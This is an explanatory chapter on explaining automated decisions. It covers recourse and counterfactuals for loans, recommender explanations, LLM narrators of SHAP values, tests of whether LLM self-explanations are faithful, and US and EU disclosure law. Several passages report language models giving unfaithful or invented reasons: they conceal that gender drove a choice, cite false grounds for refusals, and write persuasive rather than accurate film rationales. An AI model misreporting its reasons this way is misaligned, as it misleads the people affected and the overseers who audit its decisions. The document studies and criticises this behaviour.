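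Even a correct causal model doesn't show how difficult an action is for a particular person. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, gave 20 online workers pairs of ways to turn a loan refusal into an approval. The workers preferred the nearer option in only 64% of cases. The researchers' estimates of which changes were difficult matched the workers' choices in only 36%.

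They then interviewed 41 people twice. In the first session, each person chose between 25 pairs of options, and a statistical model used the choices to estimate how burdensome that person found each kind of change. In the second, participants preferred the option estimated to be less burdensome for them over the nearest option 80% of the time. Participants also had firm limits. One ruled out any credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of punctual payments, and another ruled out income rises of more than 20%. Whether the target was a round number made no difference.

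The participants only imagined being refused, and many probably came from university mailing lists, so the exact percentages may not hold for real borrowers. But lenders can easily apply the practical lesson by asking applicants what they are able to change. Research on recourse is also moving from constraints that apply to everyone to individual ones, as in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026).

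### Rules under which the outcome stays the same

An anchor is a rule, such as "if there is a recent default, refuse", that almost guarantees the present output whatever the other features are. It shows what keeps the outcome the same rather than what would change it. The researchers who created LIME introduced anchors in 2018, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) classes them as sufficient conditions that hold near one instance.

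For the applicant with 0.39, the rule "payment record 0.3 and savings 0.2" leads to refusal in 94% of cases if all values of the other two features are equally likely. Adding her income of 0.5 makes refusal certain, because even the longest possible time in her job would bring her only to 0.41. An explainer who requires 90% certainty would give her two reasons, and one who requires 95% would give her three.

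Anchors work well for the applicant with a default and very high debts, because a rule can show that either is enough for a refusal. But he might conclude from "recent default: refused" that clearing the default would help, when his debts alone would still get him refused. He also needs a counterfactual, which shows what changes would be enough to alter the outcome.

### Who chooses among the counterfactuals

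Even in the small linear example, there are infinitely many ways to gain 0.11 points. Several can be equally near, and any method that shows only one must choose between them. The lender could choose in its own interest, like the imagined bank that told a woman about her income but not her gender.

Showing several counterfactuals reduces this problem but reveals more of the model. Wachter and colleagues present counterfactuals as a way to explain decisions without giving away trade secrets or helping people game the system. One counterfactual reveals little, but this applicant could change the outcome with any one of three changes, of 0.275, 0.367 or 0.55. These sizes are inversely proportional to the weights, so anyone who sees all three and knows the score is linear can work out that the weights are in the ratio 4:3:2.

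Whether this is harmful depends on the features. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) separates gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome it is meant to predict, from improvement, which changes both. In its example of a company screening software engineers, completing a master's degree counts as improvement because it makes the applicant a better engineer, while installing a tool that makes automatic daily contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counts as gaming.

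### Advice that expires

A lender may retrain its model before the applicant comes back. König and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining made earlier advice invalid, sometimes even when the data stayed the same. Their own concern is that the advice can make itself invalid.

Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants with busy GitHub accounts are qualified, but only 20 of 100 with quiet accounts. The company interviews anyone whose estimated chance of being qualified is at least 60% and advises the rest to be more active. Those 100 applicants all install a tool that makes their accounts busy. There are then 200 applicants with busy accounts, of whom 100 are qualified, so a model retrained on this group estimates everyone's chance at 50%, and the company rejects them all. The advice didn't help the applicants who followed it, and it harmed the 80 qualified applicants who were active from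 the start.

König and colleagues prove that advice can become invalid in this way when it relies on effects of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, instead of causes, such as training. Both ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi's least demanding actions can have this fault, because they aim to change the prediction. The remedy is to recommend the least demanding action likely to make the person qualified. In the paper's simulations, such recommendations remained valid across a wide range of settings. This approach requires knowing what causes what and may require more effort from the applicant.

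A lender could also promise to honour its advice for, say, a year. It would then have to accept some people whom its new model classifies as bad risks, but the applicant would no longer bear the whole burden of the change in model.

### Which counterfactuals lay people understand

Most counterfactual explanations name a single target, such as an income of $854. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared these with ranges within which approval is certain, such as $412 to $1,013. They showed 252 lay people loan refusals with one kind of explanation or the other and asked them 12 questions, such as whether the lender would approve a slightly different application. People who saw ranges felt they understood more and got 9.2 questions right on average, compared with 5.5 for those who saw single targets.

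This is a large difference, though the test somewhat favours ranges. People shown a range could answer some questions by checking whether a number lay inside it, while people shown a single target had to guess how close to it a number needed to be. Ranges may also mislead readers. The method guarantees approval inside the range and does not determine the outcome outside it, but a reader could easily conclude that an income above $1,013 would lead to a refusal.

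Whether people saw tables, sentences or number lines made no clear difference to their understanding, but they answered about two minutes faster with number lines than with sentences. VanNostrand and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, in which people understood more from several counterfactuals than from one, and more from changes to categories than from changes to numbers. In another experiment, people learned an abstract game faster from the nearest counterfactuals than from the most plausible ones.

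Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, used a game about feeding an alien to test two methods that let users shape the counterfactuals. Players relied more on suggestions from UFCE, which builds them from the user's feedback, than on those from DiCE, a well-known method for generating diverse counterfactuals. Suffian had helped to develop UFCE. Only 70 of the 101 participants provided usable data, and 24 of those were in a group that received no explanations.

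Developers mostly compare methods by computed scores instead. *RecourseBench* (2026) provides a common framework for such evaluations, but the scores are useful to applicants only if they reflect something applicants care about. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven common scores. Across all three topics, the number of changed features, the size of the changes and the distance from real data had almost no correlation with the ratings. The only score that correlated with them, and only weakly (0.31), measures how much closer the altered case is to its new class than to any other.

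Mushrooms were the only topic where larger and more numerous changes went with lower ratings. Liedeker and colleagues take this as a preference for small changes. But 1 is the best rating on their scale and 4 is the worst, so people preferred larger changes unless the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis. The study had at most 30 counterfactuals per topic, so it could reliably detect only strong correlations. Nobody has to act on advice about how a mushroom could have been edible, so these ratings may differ from those of someone who needs a loan.

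## Written reasons, from film recommenders to language models

Streaming services and online shops gave people written reasons for their recommendations long before language models existed. A wrong reason for a film does much less harm than wrong advice about a loan, but in both cases the reason people read may not describe how the system made its recommendation.

### "People like you rated this highly"

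Early film recommenders predicted how a viewer would rate a film by finding people whose past ratings resembled hers, known as neighbours. They then averaged the neighbours' opinions of the film, giving closer neighbours more weight. Because some people rate everything highly, the systems used how far each neighbour's rating was above or below that person's own average.

Suppose three neighbours have rated the film:

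| Neighbour | Similarity to the viewer | Own average | Rating of the film | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3.5 | 5 | +1.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 3.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2 | −1.0 |

The weighted average of the differences is (0.9 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.0) / 2.0 = 0.575. If the viewer's average is 3.0, her predicted rating is about 3.6. "People like you rated this highly" is a fair summary of this calculation, though it leaves out C, who disliked the film.

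Many later recommenders learn a list of numbers for each viewer and each film. They predict a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The numbers aren't labeled, so the calculation doesn't supply a reason that a viewer would understand. One workaround is to run a simple recommender alongside the complex one and, if both pick the same film, show the viewer the simple one's reason. But agreement on one film is weak evidence that the two work alike, since they could easily pick the same popular film for different reasons.

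### "Because you watched"

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, describe how their company produced the rows of titles labelled "Because you watched":

1. For every title in the catalogue, an algorithm ranks the most similar titles. This ranking is the same for all members.
2. The service selects the similar titles that it expects this member to enjoy.
3. Another algorithm fills the homepage with about 40 rows, chosen from tens of thousands of candidates for their relevance and variety.

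The label describes only the first step. It doesn't explain why the service built a row around this title rather than another the member had watched, or why it expected her to like these films.

Netflix also had separate algorithms for choosing what to display in support of a recommendation, such as a film's Oscar win or its similarity to something the member had recently watched. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that these algorithms select whatever will be most helpful to the member. Netflix could therefore recommend the same film to two people on the same grounds but show them different reasons.

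Netflix may work differently today. Its help pages list many other inputs, including the time of day, the member's device and languages, and how long she watched earlier titles. Netflix says the system doesn't use age or gender. A label that names one earlier title leaves out most of the listed inputs.

The label can also be true but explain very little. After a journalist watched *The Keepers*, a documentary series about the murder of a nun, the row beneath "Because you watched The Keepers" included the comedy *The Office*. According to Quartz's *Netflix finally explains how its because you watched recommendation tool works*, Netflix said that its algorithms look beyond genre and use what members with similar habits enjoyed. Presumably many people who watched one series also watched the other, but a user couldn't guess this from the label.

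### Explanations that sell

Researchers first judged such reasons by whether people accepted the recommendation. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) showed 21 explanations to 78 users of the film website MovieLens and asked how likely they would be to see the recommended film. The most successful explanation was a bar chart of ratings from users with similar tastes, grouped into good, neutral and bad. A statement that the system had been right about the user 80% of the time did almost as well, although it contained no information about the film. Some of the more technical explanations did worse than no explanation.

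Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, objected that willingness to see a film measures how persuasive an explanation is. They asked people to rate a book after seeing only the explanation, and again after looking at the book itself. If the explanation helps people judge the book, the two ratings should be similar. The chart of neighbours' ratings made people overrate the books, so the kind of explanation that had won the most acceptance in 2000 was also misleading. This is probably because a system mostly recommends things that neighbours liked, so the chart looks good for almost every recommendation.

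Two other explanations led to more accurate estimates. One listed words from the book's description that matched the user's tastes. The other listed the user's past ratings that had most affected the recommendation. The system found these by removing a rating and recalculating the recommendation, which applies the idea of changing one input and observing the output to items in the user's history.

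### Film reasons written by a language model

Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, tested whether a language model writes more useful reasons when it knows what a person has watched. They randomly assigned 759 Americans to one of three groups. One group got film recommendations without an explanation. Another got a generic explanation by GPT-4 Turbo, which described only the recommended film, and the last got a contextual one, which connected the film to others the person had seen. Participants rated up to ten films each on scales from 1 to 7. The averages were:

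| | No explanation | Generic | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Appeal and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Usefulness for deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

The differences are small. Contextual explanations raised usefulness by 0.12 points over no explanation. This gain is statistically significant in a direct comparison of the two groups, but that comparison seems to treat all 2,716 ratings as independent, even though each person gave three or four on average. In a second analysis that accounts for this, only the gains in understanding and trust (0.42 points) and in willingness to watch (0.28 points) remain significant.

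Generic explanations didn't improve results on any measure, and they may have made people less willing to watch. A service that can't refer to a viewer's history might do just as well with no explanation.

The largest gain is also the hardest to interpret. It was measured partly by the statement that the text helped the participant understand what the recommendation was based on. But Feng and colleagues had instructed the language model to highlight how the film "directly appeals to the provided viewing history". The model would have written such a text for any film, and nobody tested whether the history had affected the choice of film. Many recommendations came from a list of popular films that the participant hadn't seen. Participants therefore felt they understood the basis of a recommendation after reading a text written to persuade them.

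The model's data also recorded only which films people had watched, not whether they had liked them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it tended to treat every watched film as a favourite. They didn't ask anyone to watch a recommended film and rate it again, so the study can't show whether the explanations made people overrate films in the way Bilgic and Mooney found. One man told the interviewers that he "understood the movies weren't for me". By Bilgic and Mooney's standard, the explanation he was given succeeded, although it would lower the score for willingness to watch.

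### Language models as narrators

A language model can also describe in words an explanation that another method has computed. Anyone with the original numbers can then check the text against them.

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, present a software package that uses ChatGPT to explain SHAP values in writing. They first asked ChatGPT to explain a chart on its own. Its explanations sometimes confused the model's average output with its output for the person concerned, so a patient could have read the average risk as her own. The package therefore sends ChatGPT more information, including a table of the SHAP values, descriptions of the features, the purpose of the model and the reader's level of knowledge. It also sends a "guard prompt", which defines the symbols in the chart and states that a prediction isn't a diagnosis.

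They tried the package on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five lay people and two doctors rated how understandable the results were on a scale from 1 to 5. The lay people's average was 1.55 for the chart alone, 2.64 with ordinary ChatGPT text and 3.28 with the package's text. The doctors' averages for the same three versions were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, and they preferred short texts. With seven participants, this is only a first indication, and the ratings measure how well people felt they understood the results, not whether they understood them correctly.

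The package's own sample text shows another kind of error. It reports from the SHAP values that an enzyme called GGT raised a patient's predicted risk by 0.20, but adds that the high level is "possibly due to alcohol use", which has no basis in those values. The remark is medically reasonable, but the liver model had no data on this patient's drinking, and a patient could easily mistake the remark for one of the model's findings.

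*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, the source of the letter to a German loan applicant quoted at the beginning, measures how often narrators get the numbers wrong. Five language models each explained 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, school support and law school admission. They had to describe the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table gives the percentage of features for which they stated the right value, the right direction of influence and the right rank:

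| | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Most errors about direction were what the paper calls plausible falsehoods, in which the narrator presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In the German loan data, for example, a credit history labelled "critical" made the model's prediction more favourable, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. An applicant who read its letter would try to repair something that had counted in his favour. The letter would also make the model look sensible, because he would never learn that it favoured applicants with a "critical" history, which could be a reason to distrust it.

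When none of the three features supported the decision, two of the models generated a false reason. Their explanations to students who had never failed a class cited past difficulties in the students' records.

The errors affected women more than men. In the promotion data, having one to five years of work experience helped every employee, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important feature helped or hurt in 37% of the women's letters and 70% of the men's. Hiding gender from the narrator doesn't prevent this difference, because the error comes from the years of experience.

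Claude Sonnet 4.6 made few errors of this kind, but when the prompt included an applicant's race, it often added that race had played no part in the decision. It did this in 38% of letters to non-white law school applicants and 12% of letters to white ones. The disclaimer took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt included race and 28.0% when it didn't, so leaving race out of the prompt is an easy remedy.

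### Checking the narrator

This study and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) both check narratives in two steps. A second language model, without seeing the correct answers, lists the value, direction and rank that the narrative gives for each feature. An ordinary program then compares the list with the computed explanation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, a manual check of 100 such lists found 94 fully correct.

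He and Martens also send the errors back to the narrator for correction. Of their 100 initial narratives, 30 contained at least one error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced this to 6 in one round of revision and 3 in the next, using feedback that identified only the misdescribed feature and whether the error was in its value, direction or rank. When the feedback also included instructions for correcting the error, 9 narratives still contained errors. This surprising result comes from a single run and may be due to chance.

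Some of the remaining errors came from the model that read the narratives, which occasionally reported a mistake in a correct text. Taking a majority vote among five models improved the results for four of the five narrators. But when He and Martens added a model to make the prose smoother by suggesting better transitions and a more logical order, features ended up in the wrong rank more often on four of the five datasets.

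A lender could use this procedure before sending a letter, and should withhold any letter that still fails. But the check covers only values, directions and ranks. It would pass the remark about alcohol, since the GGT level and its influence were both correct. The check also relies on the computed explanation being correct, so if a Shapley value is misleading, even a perfect narrator will repeat the misleading result. Filling a template with CI and CU avoids the narrator's errors altogether, but the prose is stiffer.

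### Asking the model for its own reasons

When a language model makes the recommendation itself, the simplest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one, called a self-explanation. Unlike a narrator's text, a self-explanation has no table of numbers to check it against. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanations of text classifiers, avoids self-explanations for this reason and uses a language model only to describe computed scores.

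*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a language model has no access to the internal processes that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be genuine introspection. The model may also write what it expects the user to like. These are reasons for doubt, but they don't settle the matter, because an explanation could still be correct without introspection. A test is needed, and it can work from outside the model:

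1. Ask the model for a decision and its reasons.
2. Change one fact, leave everything else as it was, and ask again.
3. Check whether the decision changed.
4. Check whether the stated reasons included that fact.

The explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out a fact that changes the decision, or if it relies on a fact that makes no difference.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often referred to traits and skills (85%) and age (62%), but never to gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and kept the ages, traits and skills the same. GPT-3.5 now chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations still never mentioned gender, and one of them praised her greater life experience.

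Matton and colleagues turn this into a score by calculating two numbers for each fact. The first is how much changing the fact shifts the model's answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the answers stay the same. For gender it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The second is the share of explanations that give the fact as a reason, which is 0 for gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across all the facts, so it is high if the explanations mostly give the facts that affect the answers most.

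They applied this to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the explanations hid the influence of bias and of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer.

One weakness of the test is that a language model's answers can change for trivial reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing a comma is sometimes enough. An examiner should therefore also make a few changes that ought not to matter, and count a fact as influential only if changing it shifts the answers more than these changes do.

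Testing one fact at a time can also fail an honest explanation. Suppose a language model refused the applicant with a recent default and very high debts, and correctly gave both as its reasons. If either was enough for a refusal, changing only one would not change the decision, and the test would wrongly indicate that neither mattered.

### Do the reasons help anyone predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make a similar criticism and propose a different test. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 language models descriptions of real people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. Other language models then guessed each model's answer for a second person who differed in at most two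 features, once without the explanation and once with it.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so even the best model's explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong guesses. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

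Mayne and colleagues call this a positive case for self-explanations. The result is positive on average, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all the observers to a wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

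They also tested whether a model knows something about itself that outsiders don't. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell, but only slightly:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
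| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, which is evidence that self-explanations contain some self-knowledge. But about nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model that had to infer the reasons. Self-explanations therefore seem to be useful for prediction mostly because they draw on common sense about hearts, jobs and incomes, which different models share. This is little help to a rejected applicant if the model used to reject her has a quirk that other models lack.

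The observers in this study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested people, who predicted a model's answers more accurately and more confidently when they had its explanations. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers built the changed cases, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

A model can also state a counterfactual, such as "I would have approved the loan at an income of 45,000 euros." This is the easiest kind of self-explanation to check, because one only has to run the changed case. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) considers such counterfactuals unreliable and stresses that the check needs a new conversation, since a model that can still see its first answer may be biased by it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds that the change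 should be small and should concern the parts of a text that people regard as evidence. If large changes were allowed, the task would be too easy, since almost any model would approve a loan to a millionaire.

### Using CIU through a chat window

CIU and Shapley values need only inputs and outputs, so in principle they work for a language model available only through its interface. The explainer first has to choose the features. Single words are a poor choice, for the same reason as single pixels in an image. Matton and colleagues use features they call concepts, such as "the candidates' ages", and have another language model find them in the text and rewrite the text with different values. Changing one concept may require several edits, such as replacing "man" and every "he" to change a candidate's gender. If the model recommends films from a viewing history, each watched film could be a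 feature that is either present or absent, and its CU would always be 0 or 1, as with image regions.

One advantage of language models over most other models is that they can run with a feature missing. To test how much an applicant's income matters, the explainer can delete the sentence about it instead of filling in someone else's income. But a loan application that doesn't mention income looks suspicious, so the test may measure the model's reaction to the omission rather than the importance of the applicant's income.

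The explainer also needs a number for the output. If the interface returns only "approve" or "refuse", she can ask the same question many times and count the approvals, as Matton and colleagues did with the nurses. Counting approvals is a particular problem for CIU, which relies on the highest and lowest outputs. Suppose the model approves half the time whatever a feature's value is. If the explainer tries 20 values and asks 100 times for each, chance alone will make the highest and lowest approval rates differ by about 19 percentage points, so the feature would get a CI of 0.19 instead of 0. Asking 1,000 times for each value reduces this to about 0.06 but takes 20,000 calls per feature.

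Feng and colleagues estimate that a short exchange with a small OpenAI model costs about $0.00018, so 20,000 calls would cost $3.60. That is far too much for explaining a film recommendation but affordable for explaining a refused mortgage, at least with a cheap model and a handful of features.

Shapley values have related problems. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees of Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, and whether the guarantees hold then depends on how one computes the values. For example, a feature that never matters should get exactly 0, but random variation between answers can give it a different value.

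*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) notes that SHAP takes so much computation that researchers have seldom used it on language models that classify data. The paper applies SHAP to financial tables and also asks the language model whether each feature has a positive, neutral or negative impact. Because the question is about the task in general, the answer may reflect what the model learned about finance in training more than how it handles a particular applicant.

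User ratings can't replace such comparisons. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), people gave Shapley-based explanations of a language model's work on code similar ratings for usefulness and faithfulness. They couldn't see how the model had decided, so they may have been rating plausibility both times, which would explain the similarity.

Self-explanations and calculations can also support each other. For the applicant with a default and very high debts, CIU tests the two facts together only if someone thinks to do so, and a language model can suggest the pair by giving both as its reasons. The lender can then change both, rerun the model several times, and include them in the letter only if the decision changes. This filters out false reasons, but it won't find any that the model leaves out, and GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender. The lender should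 also test gender, age, language and similar facts in every case, whether or not the model mentions them.

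## Reasons the law requires, and how they are computed

The law in the United States and the European Union often requires lenders to explain why they refused credit. The official US commentary describes how to calculate the reasons. EU law gives people broader rights but does not specify a method.

### What a US lender has to disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender that denies a consumer credit has 30 days to notify her, and must either give its specific reasons or tell her she may ask for them. The rule, reproduced on BankersOnline, requires the "principal" reasons. Citing internal policies or telling the applicant that her score was too low isn't enough.

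The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for these rules. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that makes no sense to the applicant, such as the age of her car. Cheon and colleagues' suggestion that companies could withhold explanations from people who can't change the outcome would therefore be hard to reconcile with US law.

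The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets the lender leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant can easily guess the problem in that case, but one who reads "number of credit lines" may not know whether she has too many or too few.

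Some lenders automatically refuse any application that contains a particular fact, such as a bankruptcy, and must then disclose that fact. A lender using CIU would have nothing to put in the notice for the applicant with both a recent default and very high debts unless it tested the default and the debts together.

Querying the model doesn't always yield the reasons the law requires. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the commentary requires the lender to give the officer's reasons.

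### Below the average or below the best

The CFPB describes two ways to select the principal reasons from a credit score. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The lender can use the average for all applicants or for those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either.

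The scoring industry also uses a different comparison, which measures how far the applicant fell below the most points anyone could get for each factor. Suppose a lender's scorecard awards up to 100 points, with a minimum of 0 for each factor, and the pass mark is 60:

| | Maximum | Average applicant | This applicant | Short of the maximum | Short of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 32 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
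| Income | 30 | 22 | 14 | 16 | 8 |
| Savings | 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 49 | 51 | 20 |

The two comparisons give opposite orders for her reasons. When she is compared with the maximum, her payment record is the main reason for the refusal and her savings come last, but when she is compared with the average applicant, her savings come first and her payment record hardly matters.

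Both columns of shortfalls are familiar quantities. The shortfall from the maximum is CI × (1 − CU) multiplied by the scorecard's 100 points. Payment record has a CI of 50/100 = 0.5 and a CU of 30/50 = 0.6, so its shortfall is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) × 100 = 20 points. For income it is 0.3 × (1 − 14/30) × 100 = 16, and for savings it is 0.2 × (1 − 5/20) × 100 = 15. The same relation holds for any scorecard.

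A scorecard adds up its points, so the Shapley value of each factor, which measures its influence, is the applicant's points minus the average. The values are −2, −8 and −10, which are her shortfalls from the average with the sign reversed. CIU's contextual influence gives the same numbers if the reference for each factor is the average applicant's utility, for example 32/50 = 0.64 for payment record. With the usual reference of 0.5, her payment record would get +5 and appear to have helped her.

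The choice between the two official averages matters too. Suppose applicants who only just pass average 34 points for payment record, 16 for income and 11 for savings. She falls short of them by 4, 2 and 6. If the lender lists only two reasons, she could get any of three notices:

- compared with the maximum: payment record and income
- compared with all applicants: savings and income
- compared with those who just passed: savings and payment record

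The industry's method reverses the order of the reasons here against the average of all applicants, so it is doubtful whether it is "substantially similar" to the official methods. But its two reasons share one factor with each official list, and the official lists also share one factor with each other.

A practical drawback of comparing with the maximum is that factors worth many points tend to come first for almost everyone. Even the average applicant loses 18 points on payment record, 8 on income and 5 on savings. But the comparison does show her that any one of the three factors could supply the 11 points she needs. Comparing her with all applicants better shows what is unusual about her, but raising her savings to the average would bring her to only 59 points, and she would still fail. Comparing her with people who just passed seems the best of the three for explaining why she wasn't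 approved, since their combination of points was enough.

### When there are no points to compare

The official methods assume that each factor has its own score. A neural network or a random forest has no such scores, so the lender can't check whether another method gives results similar to those of the official ones.

Shapley values are a natural extension of the comparison with an average, because they match it whenever the model is a sum. CI × (1 − CU) extends the comparison with the maximum in the same way. But a method that follows the rules for a scorecard can break them when features interact. With Shapley values, the lender that scores employees by income and the self-employed by savings could give low savings as the principal reason for refusing an employee, even though it did not use her savings to score her.

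Shapley values that account for correlations between features are even riskier, because they can attribute part of a decision to a postcode that the model ignores. The commentary allows lenders to give as reasons only the factors they scored.

### US guidance that no longer applies

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the bureau said a lender can't excuse itself by claiming its model is too complex to explain. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, notes that the withdrawals may not be final.

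The duty remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation. Nothing in the commentary exempts complex models, and a lender that can't identify its reasons can't disclose them accurately. The withdrawal mainly removes a clear official statement that applicants and their lawyers could cite.

Some states are adding their own requirements. Starting 1 January 2027, a Colorado law re-enacted in May 2026 will require explanations of consequential automated decisions.

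### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more than credit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

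For years it was unclear what this information had to include. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered this on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

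An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the company provided nothing more. A court in Vienna then had to decide what information CK should get. Its expert recommended disclosing her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

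The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, however complex the system is, so sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't meet the requirement. The purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

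The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet used one calculation for the phone operator and described another to CK, it has to explain how it obtained the real result, and a plausible account of equal weights isn't enough.

Under the judgment, the Austrian court could also find it sufficient, for profiling like CK's, to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but it would be unwise to rely on a single counterfactual, because the CJEU also requires that people can understand which of their data the system used. A letter stating that a higher income would have led to approval leaves out any other data the system used, such as gender.

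A CIU explanation can cover both points if it lists every feature with the range of results that changing it could produce. It should also state the lender's threshold, because otherwise she can't tell whether the result would have been different.

An applicant who understands the model may still be unable to contest its decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, reports on research arguing that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. This is true of every method that only queries the model, since an explanation can describe the model accurately even when the decision is wrong. The applicant usually needs facts from outside the model, such as proof that a recorded default belongs to someone else. The GDPR separately lets her see her data and have errors corrected.

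### Decisions that are only partly automated

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The CJEU made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. If this had been the law in 2015, the Finnish applicant could have asked both the scoring service and the lender for an explanation.

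The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose provisions apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a further right. According to SmarterArticles, this right applies whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The borrower can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. This is probably the most useful of the European rules for someone refused a loan, because it offers a way to change the result as well as understand it.

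Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right. If a decision based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system significantly harms someone, they can ask the organisation using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those used to assess creditworthiness and select job applicants. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

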